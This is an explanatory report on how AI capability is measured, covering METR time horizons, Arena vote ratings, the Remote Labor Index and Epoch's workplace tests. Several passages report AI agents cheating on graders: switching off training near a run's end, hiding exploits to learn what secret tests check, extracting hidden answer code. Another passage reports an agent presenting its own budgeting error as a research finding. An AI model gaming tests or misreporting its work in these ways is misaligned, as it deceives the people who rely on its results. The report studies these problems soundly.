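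METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

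The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would produce an estimated speed-up of about 4%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

These agents had plenty of quick feedback, since anyone can time a training run, but that was evidently not enough. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project. He praised one of GPT-5.5's optimisations but described most of the rest as parameter tweaking. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end of a run.

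The human side of the comparison is very uncertain. It comes from two interviews and a model's estimates, and the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If the $2,500 is an average over the whole project, it includes the easy early gains and is too low for the late stage where the agents had to start. The agents may therefore have done better relative to people than the figures indicate.

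METR also tested only models that came before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the result is a poor guide to what the best agents could do by November. And the agents worked alone, while researchers normally use AI as a tool. Researchers working with AI could perform better than both curves, although METR's earlier trial with developers shows that AI doesn't always help.

### When the model cheats

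An automatic grader can pass a run even if the model didn't solve the task. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests checked. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its ReAct harness, a basic loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

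The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if these runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, at least 24 times as long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that difference equals more than 16 months of progress.

The gap is probably so wide because the suite has few long tasks. When the cheating runs count as passes, few failures remain among the longest tasks, so the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until task lengths far beyond the longest in the suite.

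The 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol counts every task on which the model cheated as a failure. It could be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them all as successes is worse, because it credits the model for answers it found instead of working out. The 11.3-hour figure is also closer to what a customer would get, since code that passes only by exploiting a grader is useless outside the test.

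Even the lower figure depends on METR detecting cheating, because any cheating it misses still counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR also believes that the instructions in the harness can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different time horizons from the same model and tasks.

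### Witkin's criticisms after the update

Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He was writing about the original suite of 170 tasks, and his main complaints are about the tasks and the people METR timed.

Witkin takes much of his case against the tasks from METR's own paper, which lists five ways they differ from real work. In the tasks, a program scores the result, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, single mistakes seldom do much damage, and the environment stays the same unless the agent changes it. METR also rated most of the tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors. No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, and Witkin thinks there is a strong case that this should have been the headline result.

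The 30% figure is now out of date. If the messier tasks were also longer, their length may explain some of the difficulty. METR's later work still supports Witkin's main point, because agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

The November update addresses part of this criticism by adding open-ended tasks and having researchers score some of the work. The results also support Witkin's criticism, since models did worse where judgement mattered. But the work-week figure is still for checkable tasks, and a longer task doesn't necessarily involve difficult colleagues, changing conditions or serious consequences for mistakes.

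Witkin also suspects that models saw some of the tasks or their solutions in training. HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks, groups similar tasks into families. He identified 35 of the 46 families that METR used. Of these, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Memorised solutions would lengthen a model's horizon, but they would speed up the trend only if newer models benefited more than older ones, which is possible because larger models can memorise more. New tasks reduce the problem while they and their solutions stay private.

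His criticism of the human sample is harder to answer. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and it had 286 successful attempts for the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Random differences between people partly cancel out over that many tasks, but a shared bias doesn't, and it could make the horizons too low or too high. If METR's contacts are faster than ordinary professionals, for example, the tasks look too short and the horizons are too low.

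Witkin adds that METR paid by the hour, so people earned more by working slowly. METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. The fastest person to finish a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate times everyone's average time. On a task that took four hours on average, at $80 an hour, that bonus was $320. Working an hour longer than necessary earned $80, so it paid off only for someone whose chance of winning the bonus fell by less than 25 percentage points as a result. The bonus would have discouraged the strongest contractors from working slowly but done little to deter anyone who didn't expect to win.

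The November update makes errors in human times a more serious problem for the longest tasks, where METR has relied mostly on estimates. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the trend. If METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for week-long ones, the trend includes a doubling that never happened. An error of the same proportion on every task wouldn't change the doubling time, because it would change every model's horizon by the same factor.

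Even a constant error affects what the horizon means for an employer. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer takes. On that estimate, a task that METR counts as 40 hours of work could take the right specialist four hours.

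## Continuous public evaluation: votes, renewed questions and daily checks

METR has had to write new tasks whenever the old ones became too easy for models. Some public evaluations instead add new material continuously, either by having website visitors ask their own questions and vote on the answers or by having organisers keep replacing the test questions. Testers can also send the same questions to a commercial service every day to check whether the service has changed.

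### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or mark both as bad, and the site reveals the models' names only afterwards. By July 2026, Arena had collected 7.15 million votes on 369 models, according to TechCentral (2026).

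Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get many strangers to apply the same grading scale. They convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. On the scale that chess players use, it is

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* is a model's rating. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The fitting program looks for the ratings that best match all the votes. As on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two models can be compared even if they have never met, and only the gaps between ratings have a meaning.

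ITHome (2026) published Arena's table for 16–22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1527 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1503. For a gap of 24 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.06)), or 0.534, so Carbon would win about 53% of the votes between the two that pick a winner. The margins of error are 10 points for Carbon and 3 for Opus 4.6, which puts Carbon's true share between roughly 52% and 55%. The lead is probably real but small, since Opus 4.6 would still win nearly half of those votes.

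The margin of error depends mainly on the number of votes. Near an even split, one percentage point of votes corresponds to about 7 rating points, so *n* votes give a 95% margin of about 680/√*n* rating points. Carbon's 4,262 votes give a margin of 10 points, which matches the published figure. More votes reduce this error but don't correct any bias the voters share.

### Two models at 1503

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and both scored 1503 in the late-November table. Given the margins of error, voters might prefer either model in up to about 51% of decisive votes.

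Arena's agent leaderboard separates models that are tied on text. It uses signals from people's working sessions, such as file downloads, complaints and how well the model responds to correction. In the same week, Fable 5.2 scored 27.4% and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 13.2%, although both scored 1503 on text and ran at maximum effort. Agent scores can be negative, so they aren't shares of tasks completed. Opus 4.6 was not in the leaderboard's top ten. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), also based on agent sessions, put Fable 5.2 107 points ahead of the next model.

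Arena chooses these signals and had redefined two of them that autumn. It changed one because the old version gave newer models too little credit for avoiding mistakes. These changes make comparisons across months risky, but they don't explain a twofold difference between two models in the same week's table.

One likely reason for the tie on text is that many prompts are too easy. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. The judge was a later version of GPT-4 and may have favoured GPT-4's answers, but that wouldn't explain such a large difference between topics.

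Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that 5.5% of prompts are expert-level. If a new model won 70% of the votes on those prompts and 50% on the rest, it would win 51.1% overall. That would give it a lead of about 8 rating points, which is less than Fable 5.2's margin of error.

But harder topics don't always separate the models. In the coding category of Arena's text leaderboard in mid-October, Opus 4.6 and the much newer Opus 5.5 both scored 1550 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1542, according to ITHome. First and tenth place were 22 points apart, compared with 139 on the web development leaderboard. Building a working site is harder than answering a typical coding question, but also easier to judge, because a voter can open the site and try it.

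Voters often can't check an answer, or don't bother to. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students re-judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13b, spending three to five minutes on each and using a search engine to check facts. The public had chosen GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time, while the students chose it 87% and 89% of the time. The public's votes imply a lead of about 250 rating points, and the students' imply 330 to 370. The public's votes therefore understated the lead by at least a fifth, which Chiang and colleagues attribute mostly to voters' mistakes and the factual errors they overlooked. The effect could now be larger, because a 2026 model's errors are probably harder to spot than those of Llama-2-13b.

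Differences in taste also limit the ratings. Even the experts disagreed with each other on 10% to 20% of the comparisons, mostly because the prompt had no right answer. If two models both write good poems, voters will split between them however capable the models are. This may be why the ratings are so close together. In a 2026 snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard, IBM's Granite 4.1, a small open model, is 200 points below the leader, which means it would still win about one vote in four against the leader.

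The tie at 1503 is fairly good evidence that people with ordinary questions don't prefer Fable 5.2's answers to those of Opus 4.6, even though Fable 5.2 costs 60% more per token. The older model may be the better purchase for someone who only wants answers to such questions. I don't think the tie is evidence that progress stopped in February.

### Length, formatting and other biases

A long answer with headings and lists can look thorough even if it adds little. If presentation raised a model's odds of winning by 15%, it would add 24 points to the model's score, which equals Carbon's lead over Opus 4.6.

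Statisticians can estimate such an effect by adding a term to the rating formula:

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + *β* × (A's length − B's length)

The program estimates *β*, the effect of answer length on votes, together with the models' strengths. The resulting ratings describe how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. The formula can include counts of headings or bold phrases in the same way.

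Arena used this method in May 2026, when it began counting votes from direct chats that it had converted into blind comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

The right correction for style depends on what people are using the models for. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard to the unadjusted formula after finding that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. An adjustment can also remove a real advantage. Some answers are longer because they contain something the reader needs, and vote counts can't show whether the extra length is useful or padding.

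### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets some of its lead from luck.

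To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the first pair's margins of error overlap, so the scores don't conflict. That is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

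The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

The estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the variants. After 3,000 votes, each rating has a standard error of about 6 points. If all 50 variants are equally good, the highest rating will on average be 2.25 standard errors above the mean, a gain of 14 points, which is close to LMArena's figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, so voters must like some variants more than others. The gain then comes mostly from selecting a variant that voters prefer, rather than from luck. Arena considers this selection a service to developers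 and users, but Singh and colleagues worry that it produces models that suit Arena's voters without being better at anything else.

Singh and colleagues also object that models get unequal exposure. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but listed only 47 as retired. More exposure gives a developer more prompts and votes to train on. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the live site.

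Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several Cohere employees helped write the paper, and Cohere competes on Arena and believed that its models appeared there too rarely. Arena's business depends on trust in its rankings and on cooperation from the large developers. Arena maintains that any company could test several variants, but it promised to say so explicitly in a future policy, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear.

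Arena has since changed several of its rules. In July 2025 it began to give less weight to comparisons that occur often, and in September it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that it had tested before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in to reduce the effect of luck on the first score. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises a public list of retired models and requires developers that offer early access through Arena to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. In 2025, Meta had ranked above other leading models with a version of Llama 4 that differed from the public one.

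The policy doesn't adopt the paper's main recommendation, to publish every private score. Developers may still withdraw an unreleased model, and the only stated limit on variants is Arena's capacity. Arena also still shows new and leading models more often. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed releasing all of Arena's data, which would remove the advantage of privileged access, but Arena releases only part of it.

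### New questions, and questions without an answer yet

Visitors write their own prompts, so Arena has no fixed set of questions that could leak into training data. Some prompts do recur, and in 2025 Arena's filter for over-represented prompts removed about 10% of votes.

LiveBench's organisers regularly replace its questions, and a program grades the answers against a key, so neither a voter's taste nor an AI judge affects the score. The questions must have answers that a program can check, which excludes most writing and advice. If a model scores 70% in spring and 65% in autumn, the autumn questions may have been harder, unless running the same version of the model on both sets shows otherwise. New questions also offer less protection against inflated scores if they follow an old pattern, since developers can train models on thousands of similar examples.

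Forecasting contests go further, because nobody knows the answers when the model responds. A contest might ask for the probability that a central bank will raise interest rates before March. The Princeton team subtracted the Brier score from 1, but contest organisers often don't, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

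Identifying the better forecaster takes many questions. Suppose each event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected advantage is only 0.01 per question, but the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.09. An average difference of 0.01 becomes statistically significant only after about 320 independent questions. Real contests often need more because their questions are related, and an event such as an unexpected war can decide dozens of them at once.

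Whether a model "beats human forecasters" also depends on which humans it is compared with. The average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, and a small group with a proven record can be more accurate still. A model that can see a prediction market's current odds can score well by copying them. A fair comparison gives people and models the same questions on the same day, with access to the same information.

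Even a fair contest tests only part of a forecaster's work. Contests favour events that will resolve soon and unambiguously, and forecasters don't have to decide which questions are worth asking. A good average score can also hide poor judgement about rare disasters, because putting every 1% risk at zero barely hurts a forecaster's score until one of those disasters happens.

### When a service changes without a new model

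A company can replace the model behind a product name without telling its users. Researchers who compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's underlying model found clear differences in how they handled several tasks. To avoid this problem, developers also sell dated versions that are supposed to stay the same.

A date-stamped version of a model can still get worse if the company changes the software or hardware that runs it. In September 2025, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults in its infrastructure, one of which sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Many users noticed nothing because the faults affected only some requests.

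Arena's ratings are poorly suited to detecting such faults. By late November, Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes, about 4,800 more than five weeks earlier. If a fault had cut its win rate from 50% to 40% throughout those five weeks, its overall rating would have fallen by only about 4 points.

A daily check with fixed questions detects changes faster. A tester sends the same prompts to the same dated version every day, with the same settings, and records how many answers pass. But daily scores are noisy. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of a day's score is 4 points, and a drop from one day to the next must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing whole weeks lowers this threshold to about 4 points. A fault that spoils one answer in 20 lowers the score by 4 points, so it could go unnoticed for weeks.

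Testers can make the daily check more sensitive by choosing questions that the model has always answered correctly, so that any cluster of failures is suspicious. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a year of daily comparisons would produce about 18 false alarms even if the model never changed, so testers should count a sudden drop only if it recurs in a fresh set of runs.

### Complaints that rise while the model stays the same

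User complaints can reveal faults that a test misses, but they also increase for other reasons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only comparisons between fixed model versions. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

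In 2024, "both are bad" votes kept rising, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes didn't change. If one of the models had deteriorated, it should also have lost more often to the other. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared among returning voters. Later newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests they had already got used to better models elsewhere.

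The study can't fully rule out harder questions as a cause, because the records don't include the text of the prompts. But the increase was still 1.30 points a month on short, easy English prompts. The records also identify voters by network address, which several people may share. The votes end in August 2024, so the monthly rate may be different now. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat a wave of complaints as proof that a company has made its model worse.

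Chen and colleagues also tested a way to separate changes in the voters from changes in the model. For each of 18 models, they used votes on all the other fixed models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. A model whose ratings still worsen after such a correction may have a real fault.

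The same idea works for automatic checks. A tester can run an open-weight model on their own computer alongside the commercial service. If both scores fall on the same day, the likely cause is the grading program or the harness. If only the service gets worse, the tester can compare its dated version with the one the company updates to see whether a new release is responsible. Repeating the questions from several accounts and at different times of day also helps, since a fault like Anthropic's may affect only some users' requests.

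## Real work samples judged by professionals

Many of Arena's voters choose between answers that they can't check. A client who has paid for a floor plan or an advertisement has to judge more strictly, because a file that isn't usable has to go back. Since 2025, several organisations have given AI agents this kind of work and asked people who know the trade to judge the results.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

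Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects that freelancers on the job platform Upwork had completed for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, runs the index with Scale AI.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* collected work from 358 freelancers and cut 550 candidate projects to 240. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and about $600, and the whole set is worth almost $144,000. One of the longest projects, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features, took the freelancer 60 hours.

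The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out physical work, work done directly with a client (such as tutoring), and work whose success takes months to judge (such as improving a site's search ranking). *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that judges had to be able to see or hear the result. This is why the projects lean toward design, video, audio and architecture.

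Three judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The freelancers' rate is 100% because the organisers kept only complete work of professional quality. Agents are therefore compared with freelancers' successes rather than their average performance.

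The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful judging than it seems. When the index started, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Agreement on borderline work matters much more now that agents pass more often.

### From six projects to 99

The published rates correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240.

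| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
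| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale Labs says that only the 230 private projects count toward the leaderboard, but these rates don't correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 230, so the ten public projects are probably included too. A model trained on those ten could gain up to 4 percentage points.

The first increase, from six projects to ten, is small enough to be luck. Fable 5 then scored nearly four times the previous record, a month after HRD America's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (June 2026) described a plateau and quoted a Scale AI researcher, Sehwag, who "wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump".

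Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's pass rate as 16.1%, the figure first published. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the testers had evaluated only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had passed 35 of them (16.1%). If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6% (35/240). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which fits 38 passes out of 240. Fable 5 apparently passed three of the 22 missing projects, so leaving them out had barely changed the result.

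Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports the newest results, from the leaderboard of 10 November. Fable 5.2 passed 99 projects, almost twice as many as the next model. The standard error is about 3 points, so the 95% range for its pass rate is roughly 35% to 48%.

The Center for AI Safety claims that the best rate doubles every three months. This fits the results so far, which rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, in just over a year. The trend can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take the rate past 100%. The centre's suggestion that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people is a forecast from an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI.

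### How much of the rise is due to the models?

The test set-up improved along with the models. In October 2025, an agent could spend $30 on a project. According to Brand and Burnham, it had one hour and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, both with an added tool for operating graphical programs by looking at the screen and clicking.

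The July set-up also added a second agent to review the work. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client might. The first agent then revises the work until the reviewer approves it or the spending limit is reached. The Center for AI Safety added the reviewer because agents tend to overrate their own work.

More time and software don't seem to have helped much on their own. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more programs when it passed nine projects. The reviewer may have helped more, but the Center for AI Safety reports only that it improves results, without giving a figure, and the leaderboard has no older model in the July set-up. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from Opus 4.6's ten projects to Opus 4.8's 20 came from the model and how much from its harness. Running Opus 4.6 again with the reviewer would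 show how much each contributed.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both used Claude Code and the reviewer. Fable 5 passed 18 more projects, a lead of 7.5 points with a standard error of about 3, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5's tokens cost more, and the testers set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them. A larger budget could have helped Opus 4.8 only on projects where it reached the limit, so most of the gain probably comes from the model.

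The same is likely true of the jump from Fable 5.1's 43 projects to Fable 5.2's 99, if both had similar budgets and harnesses. But the sixteenfold rise since October 2025 overstates how fast the models improved, because the first agents worked under conditions that probably hid some of their ability.

The value of a pass also depends on its cost. A $150 cost limit is three-quarters of the median project's price, and the client pays for failed attempts too.

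### How the work fails

In the original paper, 45.6% of the failed projects contained work of poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped too early. Another 17.6% had technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files. In 14.8%, parts of the work didn't match, such as a house that changed shape between two views. These figures add up to more than 100% because one project can fail in several ways. The few successful projects mostly involved sound effects, logos, advertising images, reports, data collection, or separating a voice from music.

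Those figures describe the agents of 2025. By July 2026, the mistakes were often harder to see. One project was to make a new version of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude on close inspection. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

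A project's length doesn't predict whether an agent will fail. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. METR's time horizons depend on success rates falling as tasks get longer, which they do for software tasks. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the models still couldn't do it, while they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. With only 15 to 38 successes per model, the shape of the trend is uncertain, but a steep decline like the one METR finds in software should have been visible.

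### AI judges were too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to see whether it could replace the human judges. The agent opens both versions of the work in the appropriate programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold until its acceptance rate on four earlier systems roughly matched the human judges' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

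| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The AI judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and the human judges accepted 15, so at least 28 of the AI judge's acceptances were wrong by the human standard.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the shapes, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

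The calibration may also have been too loose, because it matched the total number of acceptances, which a judge can get right while accepting the wrong projects. The new agents had also revised their work until an AI reviewer approved it, which favours work that looks good to an AI. Testing the judge on work produced without the reviewer would show how much this revision process contributed.

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers could use it to compare models between rounds of human judging, but not to establish how much of the work a client would accept.

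### Epoch AI tests models on its own jobs

An employee's tasks depend more on the standards of a particular workplace than freelance briefs do, since those are written for strangers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026) reports that AI systems failed every task that Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, gave them from his own work. One agent, asked to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, got part of it onto one site and messed up the footnotes. Ho estimated a 10% chance that an AI would be able to do that whole task by the end of 2026.

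Epoch expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

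The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

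In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the employee standard.

Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task before the October results because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task makes sense in a test meant to find what models can't do, but it means a model could fail every remaining task and still be able to do some of Epoch's work. If Epoch had kept the chart task and the leaders had scored 100% on it, their average over 12 equally weighted tasks would have been about 68%.

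With only 11 tasks, the results are also compatible with occasional success on other tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 17.9% of the RLI's projects, and an agent with that chance of passing each of 11 independent tasks would fail all of them about one time in nine.

### Why 65% of a rubric isn't 65% of the way to automation

A rubric counts the requirements a model meets, but some requirements are harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, and the 65% of requirements that the AI meets account for four of those hours. A person still has to do the other six hours of work, and if finding the AI's mistakes takes three more, the employer saves only one hour.

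Some mistakes also remove the value of work that the rubric has already credited. Astra's report could have had a clear structure and correct arithmetic, but its main finding was an artefact of a bad setting, so a reader who trusted it would be worse off than one who had no report.

The same caution applies to a larger test that Google DeepMind developed with Artificial Analysis. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) describes its 200 tasks, which experts from 83 occupations helped prepare. Each would take a specialist three to eight hours. In one, the agent has to compare a five-storey building's plans with its elevations and find doors and windows that don't match. Fable 5.2 led with 56.6%, which is the weighted share of the harder criteria it met, not the share of projects it finished without errors.

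Upwork uses a stricter rule in its index of 322 completed client jobs. Experts wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and marked some as critical. An agent gets no credit for a job if it misses any critical criterion, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. This is closer to how a client decides, though someone still has to choose which criteria are critical.

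A partial score can also make progress look slower than it will feel in use. When a model's score rises from 65% to 90%, an employee may still have to check everything it produces. Once the model reliably meets the last few requirements, the employer can hand over the whole task, as Epoch is starting to do with its basic charts.

### Higher scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the RLI with two other tests of professional work and found that AI models scored much higher on the other two. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and Mercor's APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

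| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Source | Real freelance projects | Written by experts, then made harder for models | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical result | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Written answer | Office documents |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones | Only those needed |
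| Judge | Experts compare with a person's work | AI applies a rubric | Experts compare with a person's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The type of output explains the gap between GDPval and the RLI better than the time the tasks take people. Models scored far lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks. Models are much better at writing a report or a spreadsheet than at editing a video, and the RLI's agents lacked some of the tools professionals use. They worked on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't run, and some relied on a separate video generator that often garbled text.

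Grading adds to the difference between the GDPval and RLI scores. GDPval's experts chose which work they preferred, and its 74% combines 60% wins and 14% ties. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, these experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a reference set. In a simplified case without ties, two judges would agree about 71% of the time if each made a mistake 18% of the time. They would then prefer the AI's work in 18% of comparisons even if it were always worse. Disagreement between judges can't produce a score of 74% by itself, but it keeps scores away from zero in a way that the RLI's stricter question does not.

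APEX-Agents is harder than GDPval partly because it used AI models to make its tasks more difficult. The agent also has to find the relevant facts among documents about other clients and unfinished projects, while GDPval supplies the information needed or requires the model to find it on the web. Web access can also make some GDPval tasks easier. About 5% call for an analysis as of a past date, so a model may be able to look up what happened next.

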